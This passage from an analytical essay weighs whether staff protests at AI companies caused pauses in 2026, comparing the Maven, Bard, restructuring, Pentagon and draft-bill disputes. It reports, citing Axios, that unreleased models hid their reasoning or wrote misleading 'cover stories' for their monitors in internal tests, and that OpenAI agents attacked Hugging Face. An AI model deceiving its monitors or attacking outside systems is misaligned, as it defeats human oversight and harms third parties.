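The petition's request had the least effect on the pauses. In its August announcement, Anthropic distinguished pacing within a company, where managers choose safety over speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the industry, which needs verifiable coordination with government. The signatories had asked for help with pacing across the industry. The companies instead paused individually, which the signatories hadn't requested and which Amodei and others had said was hard to sustain.

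The accidents explain when the summer pauses happened and much of what the companies fixed. Earlier safety work gave both companies methods they could extend quickly. There is little evidence that open protest by staff started any of the pauses.

### When management joins the protest

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors tried to remove a chief executive who wanted to stay, but by the summer of 2026 chief executives were signing the same petition as their staff. Axios reported that Sam Altman said on 29 July, the day after the petition came out, that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders had signed. The petition was hardly an objection to the decisions of the people with the authority to stop training, since they were now calling for a slowdown too.

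If a company's leaders publicly support a coordinated slowdown, their staff could become more powerful. An employee who wants a release delayed can quote her own chief scientist, and a manager will find it harder to call her an alarmist. Such support can also take the pressure off management. If everyone agrees that governments must coordinate a slowdown, an employee who demands more from her own company may seem to be asking it to fall behind its rivals.

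The leaders' behaviour gives some support to both readings. OpenAI released Astra three days before Pachocki warned against scaling at full speed. But in September it halted its most advanced training and gave up a planned release, even though Anthropic had just released a new model and no agreement required anyone to wait. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 during that halt, which illustrates why companies dislike stopping alone.

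Amodei's evaluator plan shows that a company can deliver less than it promised. Mowshowitz called the plan an excellent commitment, and OpenAI then matched it, but he found that neither company had given evaluators the full access an employee has. He attributes this to the expense, the inconvenience and the companies' wish to protect intellectual property. None of these reasons requires bad faith, but they would also hinder a larger agreement.

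### Common limits and unreleased models

OpenAI published its new safety requirements on 18 November, and a spokesperson later said they could slow the pace of releases. The company had released GPT-6.2 Astra the day before, so the requirements' effect on a major launch is not yet known.

Four days later, Pachocki (2026) addressed the coordination problem in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that companies should compare their progress using perplexity, the measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree on a limit and promise not to cross it until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. One milestone he suggested was an alternative to reading a model's written reasoning. He thought AI might start improving its own training methods as early as 2027, which could let capabilities advance faster than monitoring.

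OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its internal code, and Pachocki reported the results as cross-entropy loss, the logarithm of perplexity. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. He expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. That range is an extrapolation, not his proposed limit. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

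A limit on perplexity alone would leave a large gap. Perplexity describes pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, but reinforcement learning, which both companies had paused in the summer, can later make the model much more capable without changing the figure. Companies also train on different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Pachocki knows this and wants to combine perplexity with other measures, but companies could disagree about each one he adds.

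Many of the people working on these models wanted more than a future agreement. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than any on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. They also said the models had been hard or impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

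Some of the sources thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about whether companies should stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. That would slow public releases sharply, but perhaps not the development of more capable models, since a company could use its unreleased models to help build their successors. The risk of an escape would also remain. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

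Several employees told Axios that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that the executives would put profit first. This was dissent in the older sense of staff opposing their leaders, even though the executives had been calling for a slowdown for months. The leaders' essays had evidently not reassured everyone, but the sources were anonymous and Axios chose whom to quote, so the report can't show what share of staff agreed with them.

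### Anthropic's delayed pre-training

The best candidate for a pause without an accident is Anthropic's delay in training its next model. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had put off pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment, and said that no particular incident had caused the delay. The Associated Press reported that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

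UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that smaller research runs continued and that Amodei conceded they would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It also planned to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to make later models more capable. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Fable 5.2 had come out three weeks earlier, so the pause almost certainly did not cover every new model that autumn.

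METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, stopping completely for six weeks would lose as much progress as stopping for twelve weeks would have in 2025. Anthropic's stop was only partial, so the real loss should be smaller.

The dates rule out some explanations that involve staff. Tech Trenches pointed out that Anthropic had disclosed the delay on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, so it can't have been a response to the Axios report or Shaya Zarkesh's letter, which both appeared in late November. The petition, Coxon's resignation and the summer accidents all came early enough to have had some influence. Amodei denied only that an incident directly caused the delay, so the accidents could still have contributed by leading Anthropic to raise its standards.

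The April security push, which came from Anthropic's own security team, also fits the company's stated aims. That team's continuing influence is probably the simplest explanation, although outsiders cannot compare it with the influence of the many employees who had signed the petition.

Tech Trenches doubts how much the delay shows, because outsiders never saw the original November schedule and Anthropic alone will decide when its work is good enough to start. It still believes that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It compares the delay with a longer one that got less attention. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If that is right, Anthropic's longest known delay of 2026 began before the accidents and the petition.

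Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reported. The rise may have had little to do with Amodei's essay, since index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close. But staff can still cite it to any manager who says investors would never accept a delay.

Altman and Greg Brockman responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people. Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Amodei had taken a step in the right direction but badly underestimated the time needed. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants companies to pause research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal.

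## When staff objections have won

It is hard to judge staff's bargaining power from the pauses of 2026, because accidents were pushing managers to pause too. AI staff have also fought their employers over military contracts, corporate structure and legislation. Companies gave way in several of those disputes, though usually only in part.

### Project Maven and the optimistic case

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Reporters revealed the contract the following March. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel it and stay out of the business of war, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff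 that Google would not renew the contract. She gave the backlash as the reason, according to The Next Web's *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (2018). No company has attributed a pause in training to staff protest as plainly as Google did this decision.

Google still worked on Maven until the contract ran out in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) reported that executives had played it down as a $9 million contract while expecting it to grow to $250 million a year. Even the larger sum would have been about 0.2% of the $111 billion in 2017 revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company. More than 700 academics also supported the staff by signing their own letter against the contract.

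Maven became the main example for people who thought AI staff could restrain their employers. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) followed labour economics in defining bargaining power as how much one side can hurt an opponent that refuses its terms, and how well it can bear having no deal itself. He thought AI staff had a great deal of this power because their employers couldn't easily replace them or operate with only a few staff, and companies that sell to the public have to worry about public opinion. He quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, saying that researchers were in short supply and that they "individually have a lot of power".

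Belfield qualified his argument, noting that AI staff had no unions and that non-disclosure agreements kept many of them quiet. He expected universities to train many more AI specialists and left open whether demand would grow faster than supply. A larger workforce might not share the outlook of a small one whose members had all met at the same conferences. Two Google employees had already complained in 2018, during a dispute over a censored search engine for China, that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

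Staff won a victory at Google that lasted less than seven years. The company published principles in June 2018 that ruled out AI for weapons, then removed that pledge in February 2025. The drone work that staff had opposed also continued, because Amazon and Microsoft took it over, as *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) recounts.

### Bard

Google's staff had much less success when they objected to a launch. On 21 March 2023, Google released its chatbot Bard, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In April, The New York Times reported that two employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the release because they believed Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper's sources, their director, Jen Gennai, changed their document to remove their recommendation against the release and play down the risks.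 Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the document's list. She also said the reviewers weren't supposed to judge whether to go ahead, because Bard was an experiment.

Other employees agreed with the reviewers. Bloomberg News reported that nearly 7,000 people had seen an internal message from a colleague who called Bard worse than useless and asked Google not to launch it. But seeing a message shows much less support than signing a letter, and nobody outside the company knew about the dispute until Bard was public.

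Google limited the first release, calling Bard an experiment and putting users on a waiting list, though a cautious company might have done that without any staff objections. It didn't wait for the reviewers to be satisfied, because Microsoft had put a chatbot into its search engine in February and Google made most of its money from search. Managers could give up Maven and lose only a fraction of a percent of revenue, but they thought the Bard release might decide the future of the whole business.

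### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a public purpose. The nonprofit would have held shares but lost control. In April 2025 twelve former employees submitted a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit arguing that the plan would betray OpenAI's mission. They said the company had used the nonprofit's control as a selling point when recruiting them. About ten former employees also joined academics and others in a public letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the change.

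OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all, crediting conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The business still became a public benefit corporation that October, without the old cap on investors' returns. The attorneys general attached conditions about safety oversight.

The former employees could describe what OpenAI's leaders had promised them, which few outsiders could do, but they could not stop the plan themselves. The attorneys general could go to court to block it, and Musk, Meta and a large group of charities were all pressing them to act. OpenAI might well have retreated even if its former employees had said nothing. Their part in the dispute is best understood as expert testimony that carried weight because the attorneys general had legal power and were already listening.

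### The military contracts of 2026

A dispute like the one over Maven began in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that AI companies allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and called the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign companies.

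Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their leaders to keep refusing the same two uses. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February, and Nolan counted nearly 900 by 10 March. The signatories thought the Pentagon was setting each company against the others by making it fear that a rival would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that they hoped to defeat this by letting everyone see where staff at other companies stood. People who want a slower race face much the same problem, since each company may fear that its rivals won't slow down.

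OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon on the day Axios published its count. It permitted "all lawful purposes", so the letter's main request had failed. Three days later, though, the company announced new terms. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out both versions:

- On surveillance, the first version barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The second bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.
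- On weapons, the wording stayed the same. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If the policy doesn't require it, neither does that clause. OpenAI argued that its models couldn't power such weapons anyway, because it supplied them only through the cloud.

The change on surveillance was substantive. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the old wording would have left location records, browsing histories and financial data from brokers open to use. Sam Altman himself went back to the Pentagon to ask for new language, and he admitted to staff that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". But OpenAI's employees supplied relatively little of the pressure. Almost 400 of the letter's first 450 or so signatures came from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity'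 with Anthropic*, and customers were boycotting ChatGPT at the same time. The concession was also easy for the Pentagon, which insisted that it had never wanted to spy on Americans.

More than 580 Google employees urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, but the company signed a deal a day later, The Next Web reported. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) put the signing at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April. The contract states that Google's models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts cited in Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) said this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. The contract also requires Google to adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

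Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote a 25-page counter-proposal to the company's Pentagon deal, with contract language and oversight mechanisms. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he describes sending it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Junior staff gave it a first review, but the senior staff never replied. Turner also tried to persuade Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to take a stand, because he thought losing Dean would be a disaster for the company. Dean had already signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, along with more than 30 other Google and OpenAI employees. Google signed the contract anyway, and Turner learned of it from a Signal group.

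He resigned in June. Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October over the military work, while the contract was still in place, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. In November two British unions asked a government committee to order a ballot on recognising them at Google DeepMind. About 1,000 staff could vote, and Google would have to respect the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. The company said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. A recognised union would fix one of the weaknesses Belfield identified, but it wouldn't give staff a veto over contracts.

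### Anthropic's draft bill

The outcry over Anthropic's draft federal bill in October 2026 also ended with a partial retreat. On the day the draft leaked, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that it would have let a court halt a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The FRONTIER Act, the competing House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders directly, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026).

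Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within two days. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws and said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. He also said the company was working on rules to stop developers shopping around for lenient evaluators. He conceded less on the power to halt a model, saying that courts should apply a "meaningful standard", but not one so high that nobody ever used the power. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought this missed the main objection, that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards. He did credit the draft with letting courts halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release.

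How much staff contributed is unknown. Mowshowitz had rushed out his first post, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, partly so that Anthropic's employees could ask questions, and Wiblin appealed to them directly. Neither says how many objected. Public criticism came from safety advocates, legislators such as Scott Wiener, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Sacks had the opposite objection, that the bill would cover too much of Silicon Valley, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026). On 5 November, the law firm Baker Botts's *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the text as an early, private draft with the same thresholds.

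### What the winning demands had in common

| Dispute | What critics asked | Likely cost to the company | Staff who acted | Outsiders who pressed for it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract | $9 million, perhaps $250 million a year later | More than 4,000 signed, about a dozen resigned | More than 700 academics | Google let the contract lapse and adopted principles it later weakened |
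| Bard, 2023 | Don't release it yet | Lost ground to Microsoft and OpenAI in search | Two reviewers, and other internal critics | None known before the release | No known delay |
| OpenAI restructuring, 2025 | Keep the nonprofit in control | Possibly billions in investment | About a dozen former employees | Two attorneys general, Musk, Meta, charities | The nonprofit kept control, but the cap on returns went |
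| OpenAI's Pentagon deal, 2026 | Refuse surveillance and autonomous weapons | The contract, and possibly government retaliation | Part of the nearly 900 signatories, at least one resignation | Customers, civil-liberties critics | Tighter surveillance terms, same weapons terms |
| Google's Pentagon deal, 2026 | Refuse classified military work | The contract, and possibly government retaliation | About 1,000 signed, at least three resigned | Campaigners and legal experts, with less publicity | Nothing in the contract, as far as is known |
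| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | Strengthen or drop it | Little now, perhaps a halted model later | Unknown | Safety groups, legislators | A promise to revise parts of it |

A plausible hypothesis is that staff win when their demand is specific, easy to grant and backed by outsiders, and lose when granting it would mean falling behind a rival. Bard and Maven fit this well. So do the two partial victories of 2026, if we consider the parts of each demand separately. OpenAI tightened the surveillance terms, which the Pentagon said lost it nothing, but left the weapons terms unchanged. Anthropic offered to give states back some of their authority, but not the power to halt its training.

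Specificity doesn't explain much about which demands succeeded, because nearly all of them were specific. Turner's was the most detailed and got no reply. A demand may still need to be specific to succeed, since a company can agree to a vague one and do nothing. OpenAI's managers, for example, could sign a petition about pacing the whole industry without changing their own plans.

OpenAI's restructuring doesn't fit well with the idea that companies give in when a demand is cheap to grant. Investors had made part of a $40 billion funding round depend on the conversion, so leaving the nonprofit in control looked very expensive. SoftBank, the main investor, then accepted the revised plan, so the demand turned out to be cheaper than it had looked. But nobody knew this in advance, and it is easy to call any demand cheap after a company has granted it. The attorneys general probably explain more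 of the outcome, because managers had a reason to concede to officials who could block the plan that they didn't have with sympathetic academics, however many there were.

Maven is also a slightly awkward case, because Google did hand business to two rivals. It could afford to, since military work was a sideline in 2018. By 2026 Google could see that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and that Anthropic had been punished for refusing them. Anthropic's refusal counts against the view that competition decides everything, since its leaders gave up government business that their rivals were glad to take. But those leaders were acting on their own principles, which doesn't show that a company would give up as much for its staff's.

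Only the Bard dispute was about the pace of releases, and one case isn't enough to show that staff always lose when a rival is close. It is still the most relevant of the six cases, because staff objected before a release and managers believed that waiting would hurt the company.

### Scarce skills and valuable shares

The optimistic case depends on AI staff being hard to replace, and their pay suggests that some of them are. Belfield cited reports from 2018 that specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A few researchers can get offers many times higher than that average, but recruiters and ordinary software engineers can't.

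Rivals are also eager to hire. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in May 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits stayed at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. It also found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's were to move to OpenAI. These figures show that OpenAI had reason to worry about its reputation among recruits, although Anthropic's rising share value may have attracted people as much as its principles did. They predate the protests of 2026, so they don't show how many people left because of those protests.

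High pay also weakens protest, particularly protest about the pace of development. If an employee owns $3 million in shares and delaying a model cuts the company's value by 5%, the delay costs her $150,000. If dropping the Maven drone contract had cut Alphabet's value by 0.2%, an employee with $300,000 in shares would have lost $600. Asking her own company to slow down may therefore cost an employee and her colleagues far more than opposing a drone contract would. The employees who threatened to leave OpenAI in November 2023 had the opposite incentive, because getting their way protected a share sale.

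Staff outside a few specialities have become easier to replace. A former Google employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff, and that companies now hoped AI might replace engineers. She said Google had closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. Belfield had listed such tools among the things that made organising possible. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues hadn't even heard of the 2026 letter. Alphabet had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 by the time of the second protest, and the share who signed fell from nearly 5% to about 0.5%.

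Google has also become more willing to fire protesters. In 2024 it fired employees who had demonstrated against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, according to *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* in HR NEWS. Liguori concluded that petitions weren't enough and that staff should have gone on strike. A strike would test Belfield's theory much better than a letter does, because it disrupts the company's work immediately. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment, and their protest helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff.

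AI staff would also have to agree on what to strike for. Liguori resigned over present military contracts, as Biddle (2026) stresses in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, and she thinks talk of "rogue" models lets leaders avoid responsibility for choices they are making now. Many people who want a slower race would put loss of control first. Other staff work at these companies because they want to build the most capable models as soon as possible. Maven's opponents needed their colleagues to agree about one contract, whereas a campaign over the pace of development has to persuade people whose whole job is to make models better.

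### Disputes that never became public

All six disputes became public, which makes them an unusual sample. Suppose staff raise 100 objections in a year. Managers accept 60 in private, staff drop 30, and the other 10 reach the newspapers, where 3 succeed. Outsiders see a success rate of 30%, but the true rate is 63%. If managers had accepted only 5 in private and staff had dropped 85, outsiders would still see 30%, but the true rate would be 8%.

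Some successes are quiet. Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms in February 2026 after an internal ethics review. No one had petitioned for it, and The Next Web reported that the withdrawal became public only in April, on the day Google confirmed its classified deal. Quiet defeats are harder to find, because a researcher who raises a worry, is told no and goes back to work leaves nothing for a reporter to discover. The Bard reviewers' objection might have stayed unknown if someone hadn't talked to The New York Times after the launch. The sample also makes outside support for staff look more common than it is, since disputes that don't interest outsiders seldom get into the press.
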